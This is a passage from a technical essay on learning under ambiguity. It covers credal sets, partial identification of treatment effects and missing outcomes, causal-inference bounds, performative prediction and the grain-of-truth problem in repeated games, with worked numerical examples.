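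Epstein and Schneider prove that, under certain conditions, all the plausible explanations come to agree on the parameter. In this example, the agent becomes certain that the common ball is black. But the next urn may still hold one, two or three other black balls, so the probability of drawing black ranges from 0.4 to 0.8. The interval has moved up by 0.1 but is as wide as before. If all the draws had come from a single urn, the interval would have narrowed to the single value 0.6, as in Marinacci's result.

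The agent becomes certain of the colour only because α is positive. If α were 0, the agent would also keep the explanation that the common ball is white and every urn held three black balls, which would make 60% of the draws black too. Its credence that the common ball is black would range from 0 to 1. With any positive α, the agent eventually discards that explanation. But the explanation could be true, in which case the agent would become certain of the wrong colour.

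Even the agent's credence about the parameter can become less precise for a while. The agent starts with a credence of exactly 0.5 that the common ball is black. After five draws, three of them black, the credence ranges from about 0.4 to 0.8 when α is 0.1.

Epstein and Schneider apply the model to the equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe assets. After t years, the investor's range for it extends on either side of the estimate by

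λ + cσ/√t,

where σ is the yearly volatility of share prices, c depends on α, and λ is the part the investor never expects to learn. They use American data from 1926 to 2004, with a volatility of 19%, and one of their investors has a λ of 1.2 percentage points and a c of about 2. The range then extends about 5.4 points each way, of which 4.2 would eventually disappear with more data. An investor who judges by the worst case and looks only one period ahead buys shares only if the whole range is above zero. If the estimated premium were 1 point, this investor would never buy, however long the record.

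As in Epstein and Seo's model, the agent decides in advance what is learnable. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this, and add that ordinary Bayesian models are an extreme case, in which the agent treats everything about the process as learnable. Their reply is fair, but the data still can't show whether the agent's decision was right.

### How people learn in the laboratory

Bland and Rosokha (2021), in *Learning Under Uncertainty with Multiple Priors*, tested part of this model on 84 students. Each student bet on marbles drawn from two kinds of four-marble urns. For one kind, the students saw the experimenters choose the urn at random from a group whose contents the students knew. The other kind held two marbles of unknown colour, plus one black and one white that the experimenters added. Students chose between sure amounts and bets on black or on white before any draws, after three draws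 and after six.

Bland and Rosokha estimate that about 60% of the students updated a single prior for both kinds of urn. About 25% updated a single prior when they knew how the experimenters had chosen the urn, but used a set of priors with a threshold when they didn't. These figures depend heavily on which priors the analysis allows. If it allows only priors over the three possible mixtures of marbles, 58% of the students seem to use sets of priors for both kinds of urn. The data strongly favoured the more flexible Beta priors used for the first two estimates, even though these include chances of drawing black that no possible urn has.

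The contents of each urn stayed fixed, so the experiment tested sets of priors and the threshold, but not sets of likelihoods. *Updating ambiguous beliefs in a social learning experiment* (De Filippis, Guarino, Jehiel and colleagues, 2016) comes closer to testing sets of likelihoods. Subjects saw what a predecessor had done and then received a signal of their own. They weighted their own signal as a Bayesian would when it confirmed their existing belief, but gave it too much weight when it contradicted that belief. De Filippis and colleagues explain this by subjects' uncertainty about how rational the predecessor was, and therefore about what the predecessor's action meant.

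### When both states can produce the same data

Uncertainty about the signals' accuracy doesn't always prevent learning. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a person is certain to learn the state if there is no share of a-signals that they consider possible in both state A and state B. For instance, someone who is sure that the signals are right more than half the time can infer the state from whether a or b is more common.

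Che, Li and Luo (2026), in *Learning Against Nature*, study a cautious agent who knows only that the signals don't mislead, meaning that their accuracy is between 0.5 and 1. The agent forms a single credence, using the rule that minimizes the worst-case expected squared difference between this credence and that of someone who knew the accuracy. After one signal in favour of a state, the rule gives that state a credence of 0.75, halfway between the 0.5 that a useless signal would justify and the 1 that a perfect signal would justify.

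If the accuracy is fixed and even slightly better than chance, this agent eventually learns the state, but slowly. Its error after n signals shrinks roughly like e^(−C√n), where C is a constant, so squaring a small error takes about four times as many signals, compared with about twice as many for someone who knew the accuracy. In the worst case, the source's accuracy gets closer to chance as the sample grows, and some of the expected gap remains even with unlimited data.

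Ranges that don't overlap can also cause trouble if they are wrong. Suppose one person thinks that a-signals make up at least 75% of signals in state A and at most 25% in state B. Another agrees about A but thinks that they make up at most 0.1% in B. If 20% of the signals are a-signals, the first person becomes certain of B. The second becomes certain of A, because a 20% share is less improbable if the true rate is 75% than if it is 0.1%.

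Members of a credal set can likewise converge on different answers. In *Asymptotic Learning with Ambiguous Information*, Reshidi, Thereze and Zhang (2025) consider an agent who estimates a quantity from sources of uncertain precision and updates each member of its credal set by conditioning. In the limit, each member assigns probability 1 to a single value, but the values differ between members and fill an interval. Reshidi and colleagues also find that a little uncertainty about precision can cause large errors.

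Suppose that many sources report a quantity with normally distributed errors, and that each source's precision (one divided by the variance of its errors) could be anything from 0.5 to 2. Some member of the set happens to give the high reports four times the weight of the low ones, while another does the opposite. If every source's true precision is 1, the two estimates end up differing by about 1.1 times the standard deviation of a single report, and adding more sources doesn't bring them closer.

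Other updating rules can do better than member-by-member conditioning. Iijima's *Efficient Learning from Ambiguous Information* compares rules by the worst-case payoff an agent can expect after many signals. If the signals' distribution is stable, maximum-likelihood updating is the most efficient rule, and member-by-member conditioning is generally inefficient, sometimes highly so. If the distribution can change, the best rule is a version of maximum likelihood that wrongly treats the distribution as stable.

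### Learning what the signals mean

The most direct remedy is to observe signals in cases where the state is known. For example, suppose every member of a credal set starts with flat density curves for both states, and their priors for A range from 0.1 to 0.9. The agent first sees signals from equal numbers of known A and B cases, with a-signals making up 60% of the signals in the A cases and 40% in the B cases. It then sees an endless series of signals from a new case, of which 60% are a-signals.

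| Known cases of each state | f_A(ρ) to f_B(ρ) | Final credence in A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.10 to 0.90 |
| 10 | 2.25 to 1 | 0.20 to 0.95 |
| 50 | 58 to 1 | 0.87 to 0.998 |
| 100 | 3,300 to 1 | 0.997 to 0.99997 |

A hundred known cases of each state nearly settle the question, but without them even endless signals from the new case couldn't do so. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Uncertain Models* (2019) gives a similar result for networks of agents that estimate likelihoods from past evidence. If that evidence is limited, the agents' beliefs settle at intermediate values and several hypotheses may remain acceptable, but if it is unlimited, only the true one does. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Gaussian Uncertain Models* (2019) extends this to normally distributed data.

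Calibration is easiest when outcomes soon become known, as they do for weather forecasts. Seeing a source's signals directly also helps. According to *Learning about informativeness* (2024), someone who observes the signals will learn whether the source is informative, but someone who sees only how other people acted on them may not.

The known cases must also be comparable to the new one. In the pandemic example, testing a random sample of the population would show how many infections had gone unconfirmed, but the ratio of confirmed cases to infections could change as testing expanded. Weapons inspectors could try their instrument in countries known to have no nuclear programme, but they would have to assume that it reacts to the geology there as it does in the country they are inspecting.

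## Partial identification: quantities that observational data cannot fix

An agent that needs cases with known states, and not just more signals, has what econometricians call an identification problem. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with first formalizing it in 1949. Koopmans separated identification from statistical imprecision, which comes from a finite sample and shrinks as the sample grows. To isolate the identification problem, he supposed that we know the exact probability distribution of the observable data, and asked what we still couldn't infer from it.

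A quantity is identified if only one value fits the distribution of the observed data. The values that fit form its identified set. The quantity is partially identified if this set has more than one member but leaves out some values that were possible to begin with.

### Missing outcomes

Molinari's *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) retells an example of Manski's. Researchers interview a random sample of homeless people and want to know what share of them will have a home six months later, but by then they can find only some of them. Suppose they find 70%, and 60% of those have a home. The people known to have a home are then 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42, of the sample. The missing 30% might all have homes, or none of them might, so the overall share is between 0.42 and 0.72.

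A sample ten times as large would also have ten times as many people with missing outcomes. Chance could easily shift each end of the range by 3 percentage points in a sample of 1,000, but by only 0.1 points in a sample of a million. The range would still be 30 percentage points wide, because outcomes are missing for 30% of people.

Researchers often get a single number by assuming that outcomes are missing at random, which here means that the missing people are as likely to have homes as those who were found. That assumption gives 0.60, but these data can't test it, and it is easy to doubt. People may be hard to find because they are still on the street, or because they found a home in another city.

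Weaker assumptions give answers in between. If the missing people are no more likely to have homes than the others, the range is 0.42 to 0.60. Adding the assumption that at least a fifth of the missing people have homes narrows it to 0.48 to 0.60. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

Bounds of this kind can settle a decision even when they are wide, although the statistician William Cochran, who considered them in the 1950s, later dismissed them as too wide to be useful. If a housing programme is worth its cost whenever more than 40% of people end up with homes, it is worth its cost at every value from 0.42 to 0.72. If the threshold is 50%, the range doesn't settle the decision, and someone who reports 0.60 is relying on the assumption about the missing people.

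### Treatment effects and the price of narrowing them

Nobody can observe how the same person would have fared both with and without a treatment, so some of the outcomes needed to calculate its effect are always missing. Suppose that half of a group of patients chose a treatment and 60% of them recovered, while 40% of the others recovered. If everyone had taken the treatment, the recovery rate would have been between 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6) and 0.8, depending on how many of the untreated half would have recovered with it. If nobody had taken it, the rate would have been between 0.2 and 0.7. The average effect of the treatment is the difference between these two rates, so it lies between −0.4 (0.3 − 0.7) and 0.6 (0.8 − 0.2).

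Before any data, the effect could have been anything from −1 to 1. The data halve that range, but Molinari shows that without further assumptions such bounds always include zero. The records alone can't show whether the treatment helps or harms on average, however many patients there are.

To narrow the range, suppose the patients came in equal numbers from two clinics. One treated 90% of its patients and the other treated 10%. At both clinics, treated and untreated patients recovered at the rates above.

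| Assumption | Average effect on the recovery rate |
|---|---|
| None | −0.40 to 0.60 |
| The treatment never prevents a recovery | 0 to 0.60 |
| Patients at the two clinics would respond alike on average | 0.08 to 0.28 |
| Both of the above | 0.16 to 0.28 |
| Treated and untreated patients would respond alike on average | 0.20 |

Each clinic's data give a narrow range for one of the options because few outcomes under that option are missing. At the first clinic, the recovery rate if everyone took the treatment would be between 0.54 and 0.64. At the second, the rate if nobody took it would be between 0.36 and 0.46. If the patients at the two clinics are alike, both ranges apply to everyone.

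Each assumption in the table could be false. Some treatments do prevent recoveries, and one clinic may get the sicker patients. The data can sometimes show that an assumption is false, as when the clinics' ranges for the same rate don't overlap, which means their patients can't be alike. But the patients may differ even if the ranges overlap.

The most precise studies don't always contribute most. In Manski's example, three clinicians' data put the probability that a patient survives at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If the probability is the same for all their patients, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6. The first clinician's range is the narrowest, but the other two give the same result without it.

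Researchers can also get a single number by asking about the effect on a subgroup instead of on everyone. Suppose the first clinic would treat every patient whom the second would treat. Then 80% of patients are people whose treatment depends on the clinic, and if the clinics' patients are alike, the average effect on that 80% is exactly 0.20. Manski objects that such studies sacrifice relevance for certainty, because a planner needs the effect on everyone. This objection is weaker when the subgroup is larger, so it is weak at 80% of patients but would be strong at 5%.

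Identification can fail because of a gap in a theory as well as a gap in the data. Epstein and Seo describe a government deciding how large an airport to build, which wants to predict which airlines will fly from it. On some routes either of two airlines could make a profit, but not both, and the theory doesn't predict which one will enter. Records of other routes help the government estimate the airlines' costs, but it doesn't understand how one airline comes to enter instead of the other and doesn't expect to learn this from more records.

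### What conditioning does inside the identified set

An agent with a single prior can always give a single answer to these questions, but Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, warns that there is "no Bayesian free lunch". When a model is not identified, the data are uninformative about some quantities, so the agent's distribution for those quantities is the same after seeing the data as before.

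In the housing example, let m be the share of the missing people who have homes. The overall share is then 0.42 + 0.3m. With more data, we can estimate the 0.42 and the 0.3 more exactly, but the data are equally probable under every value of m. Suppose one member of a credal set has a flat prior over m and another has a Beta(8,2) prior, and neither connects m with what happened to the people the researchers found. The overall share is above 0.6 exactly when m is, which has a probability of 0.40 under the flat prior and 0.93 under the Beta(8,2) prior.

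The same two priors gave these starting probabilities when the question was whether a coin's bias was above 0.6, but there the tosses brought the probabilities closer together. Here, the probabilities settle at 0.40 and 0.93 as the sample grows. The two priors' forecasts of what the researchers will find in further interviews still converge, as two people's forecasts can when they are unsure what their signals mean.

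A prior may also connect m with the observed outcomes, for example by giving probability 1 to m being within 0.1 of the rate among the people found. The data then change the agent's credences about m, but only through this assumed connection, which the agent can't use the data to test. More generally, the data show which identified set is correct, and the agent's distribution within that set is whatever its prior specified for that case.

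This distribution can make an agent look much better informed than it is. With unlimited data, the member with the leaning prior is 95% sure that the overall share is between 0.58 and 0.71, an interval that omits more than half of the identified set. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, prove the general result that, in large samples, Bayesian intervals built from the most probable values exclude parts of the estimated identified set, while frequentist confidence sets extend slightly beyond its edges.

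The remedies for belief inertia don't work here. Capping s fails because the researchers have no observations of m, so even a prior worth two observations never changes. Discarding priors that predict badly fails because all these priors predicted the data equally well.

### Keeping every prior inside the set

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2020), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, propose a credal set for this problem. They divide the prior into a part that data can revise and a part that data can't. The agent uses a single prior for the revisable part, which covers the distribution of the observable data, and admits every distribution within each identified set for the other part. The agent then conditions every prior in the credal set on the data.

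The lower probability of a hypothesis is the probability that the whole identified set is consistent with it, and the upper probability is the probability that at least some of the set is. Both come from the single revisable prior, so they are fairly easy to compute.

The table applies this to the housing example, with a flat revisable prior over the three possible results for each person (found with a home, found without one, and missing). These results always make up 42%, 28% and 30% of the sample, respectively.

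| People sampled | Set of average estimates for the overall share | Probability that it is above 0.4 | Probability that it is above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 to 0.72 | 0.58 to 1.00 | 0.11 to 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.42 to 0.72 | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.00 to 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.42 to 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.00 to 1.00 |

The credence that the share is above 0.4 becomes precise, because the whole identified set is above 0.4. But the credence that it is above 0.5 gets wider. With a small sample, the true lower end of the identified set could still be above 0.5. A larger sample rules this out, so the agent learns that its data can't determine whether the share is above 0.5.

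Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that, under mild conditions, the set of average estimates converges to the identified set with any gaps filled in. For example, if only 0.2 and 0.8 fit the data, the estimates cover everything from 0.2 to 0.8, because an average can fall between the two.

The method uses a single prior for the revisable part because that prior's influence disappears as data accumulate. A set of priors there might not converge, which is the problem of belief inertia. The method therefore assumes that the agent can learn everything the data could determine, and leaves its credences imprecise only about the quantities the data could not determine.

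Giacomini and Kitagawa applied the method to a standard model of how monetary policy affects the economy. Economists often assume only the direction of some effects in such models, for instance that a rise in interest rates doesn't raise prices. With these assumptions alone, the choice of unrevisable prior largely determined the results of an ordinary Bayesian analysis. Also assuming that some effects are exactly zero narrowed the set and could clarify the direction of the effect on output.

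Admitting every distribution inside the identified set may be too cautious. The researchers studying homelessness may have good reason to doubt that all the missing people have homes. In *Estimation under Ambiguity*, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) argue that a single prior and complete ignorance can each misrepresent what a researcher knows, and they develop a method for cases in between. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) generalizes the approach to other sets of priors. These methods give narrower answers, but the narrowing again comes from what the researcher already believed.

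An agent can choose sensibly without narrowing the set. Manski favours minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best option is smallest. In the treatment example without assumptions, the recovery rate could fall short by up to 0.4 if everyone is treated and by up to 0.6 if nobody is, so the rule favours treatment. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) uses Giacomini and Kitagawa's set of priors to choose policies in a related way. It takes the worst case in the identified set for each possible distribution of the data, then averages over the distributions with the revised probabilities. Like Γ-maximin, such a rule produces a choice without making the agent effectively sharp.

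### What a perfect trial leaves open

A randomized trial would settle the average effect. Chance would decide who took the treatment, so in a large enough trial the treated and untreated groups would be alike on average. Suppose that in an enormous trial with no dropouts 60% recover with the treatment and 40% without it. The average effect is then exactly 0.20. But this doesn't reveal what share of patients recover only because of the treatment, since nobody takes part in both halves of the trial. The two populations below would give the same results:

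| How patients respond | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover only if treated | 20% | 60% |
| Recover either way | 40% | 0% |
| Recover only if untreated | 0% | 40% |
| Never recover | 40% | 0% |

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that these are the extremes. If the recovery rates with and without treatment are a and b, the share who recover only if treated is at least a − b (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and 1 − b. Here that gives 0.2 to 0.6. If the treatment never prevents a recovery, the share is exactly 0.2, but the trial can't show that the treatment never does.

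The difference between the populations matters to a doctor who might be able to tell patients apart, but not to a planner who must treat everyone or nobody and cares only about the number of recoveries. In the first population the treatment harms nobody, while in the second a doctor who knew how each patient would respond could cure them all.

Tian and Pearl show that combining ordinary records with a trial can narrow the range. Suppose that outside the trial half the patients choose the treatment, and 80% of them recover, as do 60% of the others. Overall, 70% recover, but only 40% would have recovered if nobody had taken the treatment. At least 30% must therefore recover only because of it, and the range becomes 0.3 to 0.6. The treatment must also prevent recovery in at least 10% of patients, which neither the trial nor the records could have shown alone. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation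 with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) narrows such ranges further by using partial knowledge of what causes what.

Courts face the same problem when they ask whether an exposure caused a particular person's illness. If the exposure multiplies the risk by R, and nothing else distorts the comparison, the probability that an exposed person who fell ill would have stayed healthy without it is at least 1 − 1/R. Courts have often required R to be above 2, which guarantees a probability above one half. Tian and Pearl point out that this test is conservative. With an R of 1.5, the probability is at least 1/3 but might still be above one half.

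### The causal hierarchy

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three layers. Questions about association are about what we should expect when we see something, such as how likely recovery is among people who took a treatment. Questions about intervention are about what would happen if we did something, such as giving everyone the treatment. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened under different circumstances, such as what would have happened to a treated person if they had not received the treatment.

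*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that data from one layer almost never determine all the answers at a higher layer, a result called the causal hierarchy theorem. "Almost never" here means that the exceptions have measure zero among all possible systems of causes, as a line does within a square.

For example, the patients' records might show that half of them take the treatment, and that 60% of those who take it and 40% of the others recover. The treatment may raise the chance of recovery from 40% to 60%. Or it may do nothing, and people in good general health may be more likely both to choose it and to recover. If everyone had to take it, 60% would recover under the first explanation and 50% under the second. But any given set of records is equally probable under both explanations, so no number of records can favour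 either one.

An agent can still learn causes from observation under the theorem, but it must add some causal knowledge to the data. If the agent knows that age is the only thing that influences both treatment choice and recovery, it can compare treated and untreated patients of the same age, and the records then identify the average effect. Bareinboim and colleagues study how diagrams of such knowledge make these inferences possible. If members of a credal set disagree about the diagram, they can keep disagreeing about the effect forever.

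*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) quantifies the causal information that observational data can leave out in the worst case. It constructs a family of systems with n variables in which a description of fixed length is enough to answer every question about observations, but answering the questions about interventions takes a number of bits that grows with n². Doubling the number of variables therefore roughly quadruples the missing information, even with infinite observational data.

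Some records don't settle even questions about association, the lowest layer. The contents of a hospital's records depend on both its patients' bodies and how the hospital cares for them, and *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) finds a limit on how far anyone can separate the two. The records may not determine how a patient's outcome is associated with their underlying physiological state. If they don't, they can't determine the effect of changing that state either.

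### What passive training can teach about causes

An AI system that learns only from data it had no part in producing is a passive learner. *The Causal Description Gap* presents its result as one reason that training a system to predict observations doesn't necessarily make it good at predicting interventions. It also notes that recent tests found that language models reason unevenly about causes. The paper's result is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how large the gap is for typical questions.

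Text also contains much more than observations like those in the patients' records. A report of a randomized trial describes what happened when somebody intervened. A model that learns from the report can know the treatment's average effect without treating anyone, as a human reader can. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because the researchers who ran the trial supplied the data from the higher layer. The model still depends on which trials people chose to run and publish. If 70% of trials of a drug are published and 60% of those favour it, the share of all trials that favour it is between 0.42 and 0.72, as in the housing example.

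A passive learner may also pick up how to experiment. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) finds that purely passive training can teach a system strategies for discovering and using causes once it is able to act. Explanations in the training data were particularly helpful. According to the paper, systems that also train by acting should still develop more robust strategies.

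Intervening can settle questions that no number of observational records could. In the example with two explanations, a billion records of patients who chose whether to take the treatment would leave the odds unchanged. If an agent instead gave the treatment to randomly chosen patients, and it does raise the recovery rate to 60%, about 230 patients would typically be enough to move the odds from even to 100 to 1 in favour of that explanation.

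Without such experiments, a learner might choose between the explanations by their simplicity. Manski quotes several AI researchers who recommend this, including Marcus Hutter and colleagues, who call Occam's razor the most important philosophical tool for science. Manski knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Even if they generally are, preferring them can mislead a learner here. The explanation without a hidden cause is arguably simpler, so a learner that always preferred it would conclude that the treatment works whenever healthier people choose it. A preference for simplicity acts as a prior inside the identified set. It can make the learner's credence precise, but two learners that measure simplicity differently could disagree forever about the same records.

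Many interventions also cannot be carried out because they would be unethical, too expensive or too late. Nobody can rerun the last century with lower greenhouse gas emissions. Manski describes several dozen climate modelling groups whose models differ in structure, and says that comparing the models with the historical record has not identified a best one. He and two colleagues therefore recommend that climate scientists forecast with several credible models, and that policy makers treat each as possibly correct.

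## Predictions that change what they predict

In the cases so far, such as the bias of a coin, the quantity the agent wanted to learn didn't depend on anyone's beliefs about it. But a bank can fail because its depositors expect it to, and a published forecast can give them that expectation.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and the depositors react to it. Let f(p) be the chance of a run once the forecast is p. The forecast is accurate only if f(p) = p, that is, if p is a fixed point of f.

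Suppose a run has a 0.1 chance of happening if the forecast is at most 0.5 and a 0.9 chance if the forecast is higher. Then 0.1 and 0.9 are both fixed points, and every other forecast is wrong. A forecaster who starts at 0.3 will see runs at 10% of banks and move down to 0.1, while one who starts at 0.6 will see runs at 90% and move up to 0.9.

Suppose the agent now has a credal set containing the two Beta priors from the coin example, and it forecasts runs at one bank after another. It has to publish a single number each time, so it picks one prior and publishes the forecasts from that prior. With the flat prior, the first forecast is 0.5 and the depositors stay calm. The forecasts then have a 90% chance of settling at 0.1 and a 10% chance of being pushed above 0.5 by some early runs and settling at 0.9. With the leaning prior, the first forecast is 0.8, and the forecasts almost certainly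 settle at 0.9.

In both cases the two priors converge because they are updated on the same record. After runs at 10 of 100 banks, they give probabilities of 0.11 and 0.16 for a run at the next bank, and after runs at 90 they both give 0.89. So the credal set narrows, but the value it narrows to depends mostly on which prior the agent happened to use for the published prediction.

If the agent knows f, it knows exactly how often runs would follow any forecast, so it has no reason to be imprecise about those frequencies. It still has to choose between two forecasts, each of which would be accurate if published. Both have an expected squared error of 0.09, so accuracy doesn't favour either. The depositors would presumably prefer 0.1, which is a reason to publish 0.1 but not evidence that runs are rare.

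If the agent doesn't know f, there is real imprecision. Suppose it has published 0.1 for ten thousand banks and seen runs at a tenth of them. This record fits both an f that jumps to 0.9 when the forecast passes 0.5 and an f that stays at 0.1 throughout. The agent's credence about what would follow a forecast of 0.9 is as wide as at the start, because the record doesn't identify that part of f. Publishing 0.9 would show what follows such a forecast, but it might also cause runs.

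### When every forecast defeats itself

Now suppose that a forecast above 0.5 prompts the central bank to lend to the bank, which cuts the chance of a run to 0.1. Otherwise the central bank does nothing, and the chance is 0.9. This f has no fixed point, and every forecast misses the true chance by at least 0.4.

An agent that knows this f has no imprecision and no choice among accurate forecasts. It can calculate the expected squared error of each forecast, which is lowest, at 0.25, for a forecast of 0.5. Publishing an interval instead wouldn't help, because the central bank would react to that too, and the agent would then know the resulting chance.

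The agent can publish 0.5 and still be right in private, with a credence of 0.9. The difficulty affects the private credence only if other people can infer it, for instance from what the agent does with its own deposits.

An agent that doesn't know f and treats the banks as exchangeable tends to raise its forecast when it is at or below 0.5, because runs are then common, and to lower it when it is above 0.5, because runs are then rare. The overall frequency of runs therefore settles at one half. After a thousand banks, an agent with s = 2 has an interval about 0.002 wide around 0.5, although no bank had a 0.5 chance of a run.

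The problem arises because f jumps at 0.5. If f were continuous, f(p) would equal p for some p between 0 and 1, so at least one forecast would be accurate, though the agent might not be able to find it.

### Retraining on data that the model has changed

In machine learning, this problem is called performative prediction. Perdomo and colleagues, in *Performative Prediction* (2020), study models whose deployment changes the data they later face. A lender's model, for example, might do this by changing who gets which loan. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data its own deployment produces, which makes it a fixed point. The obvious way to look for one is to deploy a model, collect new data, retrain on them, and repeat.

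Perdomo and colleagues prove that this converges to a unique stable model if the data respond weakly enough. The condition has three constants:

- γ measures how sharply the loss (the penalty for errors) curves upwards as the model moves away from the best one.
- β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change.
- ε limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit.

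Retraining converges if ε < γ/β, and the remaining distance then shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. For a single forecast with squared error, γ/β is 1, so retraining converges if any change in p changes f(p) by at most some fixed fraction of that amount, such as nine tenths. For example, if f(p) is 0.1 + 0.5p, a forecast that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.5, 0.35 and 0.275 on its way to 0.2, as does a forecast from any other starting point eventually. When the response is this weak, the agent's forecasts approach the same value whichever member of its credal set it publishes from first.

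*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the assumptions fails. Perdomo and colleagues give a toy case with no stable point, in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever although the best choice is 1/2. In the reversed bank run, an agent that retrains only on its latest data likewise alternates, publishing 0.9, then 0.1, then 0.9 again.

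Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) show in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining converges for more problems, and can converge faster, when it also uses data from earlier rounds. Suppose f(p) is 1.25 − 1.5p for forecasts near its fixed point of 0.5. Each retraining on the latest round alone moves the forecast to the other side of 0.5 and increases its distance from 0.5 by half. Retraining on the last two rounds, pooled in equal parts, makes the forecasts converge to 0.5.

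Convergence can still lead to a bad stable model. For example, a shop might choose a stock level θ between 0 and 1 and earn a profit of zθ − θ²/2, where z is customers' interest. Full shelves attract people, so z = 0.8θ. If the shop takes z as given, its best choice is to set θ equal to z, so it cuts its stock by a fifth each round. It ends up with empty shelves and no customers, and its forecast of no interest is accurate. If it had accounted for the effect of stock on interest, it would have calculated its profit as 0.3θ², which is highest when the shelves are full (θ = 1).

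*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that there are problems in which the only stable model is the worst possible one, and worse than the best by an arbitrarily large margin. In the paper's example, this happens once ε exceeds half of γ/β, while retraining still converges up to γ/β. The shop's ε of 0.8 is in the range between these two thresholds, where retraining reliably leads to the worst outcome.

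### Players who predict each other

Depositors react to a forecast by a fixed rule, but in a game the other player is also forecasting what you will do, and their behaviour depends on that forecast.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, consider players who play the same game repeatedly. A strategy specifies an action, or probabilities for actions, after every possible history. Each player knows their own payoffs, starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by conditioning, and plays a best response to it. If each prior gives positive probability to the strategies that the others actually use, the players learn to predict each other, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which everyone's strategy is a best response to everyone else's. This condition on the priors, which Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth, guarantees the absolute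 continuity that merging requires.

The condition can be hard to meet, even though the grain can be as small as you like, because the strategy that needs positive probability is itself a best response to somebody's prior. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player believes that the other will cooperate until some date, or until somebody defects, and then defect forever. The best response is to cooperate until the other player's defection seems close enough, and then defect forever. This strategy is in the same family, so both players have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat possible (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move), the best response is no longer among the strategies they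 consider possible.

### Why the grain of truth is hard to have

No prior allows a player to learn to predict every opponent. For any forecasting rule, there is an opponent who plays left for certain whenever the rule gives left a probability of at most one half, and right for certain otherwise. The rule's forecast is off by at least one half every time, as in the reversed bank run. Every prior therefore has to leave some strategies out, and the question is whether a reasonable prior would include the ones that rational opponents use.

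Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that in many games, learning to predict an opponent conflicts with playing a best response. Suppose each player regards some set of strategies as conventional, such as those that remember only the last ten rounds. For a theory of learning to work, each player must be able to learn to predict any conventional opponent and must also have a conventional strategy that is a best response. Nachbar proves that no beliefs achieve both for both players in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and several other games, if the conventional sets are "neutral". For a wider class of games, the proof also requires the players to be impatient enough.

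Roughly, a set of strategies is neutral if it doesn't depend on the payoffs, treats all players alike and all actions alike, and doesn't shrink when a player gets more actions. It must also include trivial variants of its strategies and a deterministic version of any that randomize.

The argument is easy to see in matching pennies, where one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they don't. Suppose the matching player uses a deterministic conventional strategy. An opponent who does the same calculation and shows the other side of the coin wins every round. The matching player's strategy can be a best response only if they are so sure they aren't facing this opponent that they would never learn to predict the opponent's moves, however often they lost. But the opponent's strategy is the matching player's strategy with heads and tails swapped, so a neutral set has to include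 it.

With ten rounds of memory, for instance, the players can learn to predict any conventional opponent, but they need a longer memory to make full use of those predictions. Each player therefore ends up with a strategy that the other considered impossible. A credal set doesn't help if all its members are priors over the same conventional strategies, because those priors could agree closely and still be wrong about the opponent.

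Nachbar claims only that prediction can fail, not that it must or is likely to. A later version, *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003), extends the result to a large class of repeated games.

Foster and Young reach a stronger conclusion from different assumptions in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). They don't restrict the players' priors or even require the players to be Bayesians, but they do assume that the players don't know each other's payoffs. In their version of matching pennies, the winner gets an ice cream, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins landed, and only the winner knows how much they like each one.

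Suppose first that both players care only about the current round. If neither randomizes, their forecasts can't both be roughly right, because one of them would do better by switching. So if both forecast well, at least one must be randomizing. A perfectly rational player randomizes only if both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. After ten rounds, a player's forecast that the other will play heads might be 0.127, and the probability that the player's tastes make the two actions exactly equal at that number is zero. At least one player must therefore be forecasting badly.

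Foster and Young extend this to players who care about the future. Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires randomizing over all the actions, with small random changes to the payoffs that each player observes privately. For almost all payoffs, it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict and that play doesn't come close to equilibrium. In the published paper, they describe the forecasts as substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time.

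The proof assumes exact optimization. It doesn't apply to players who will toss a coin when two actions are almost equally good, because they don't need the coincidence. Foster and Young also limit their conclusion to the players. In matching pennies, if each player forecasts from the overall frequency of the other's past moves, average play converges to equilibrium. An onlooker could then have a precise and correct credence about the long-run frequencies while the players keep misjudging each other's next move.

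### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

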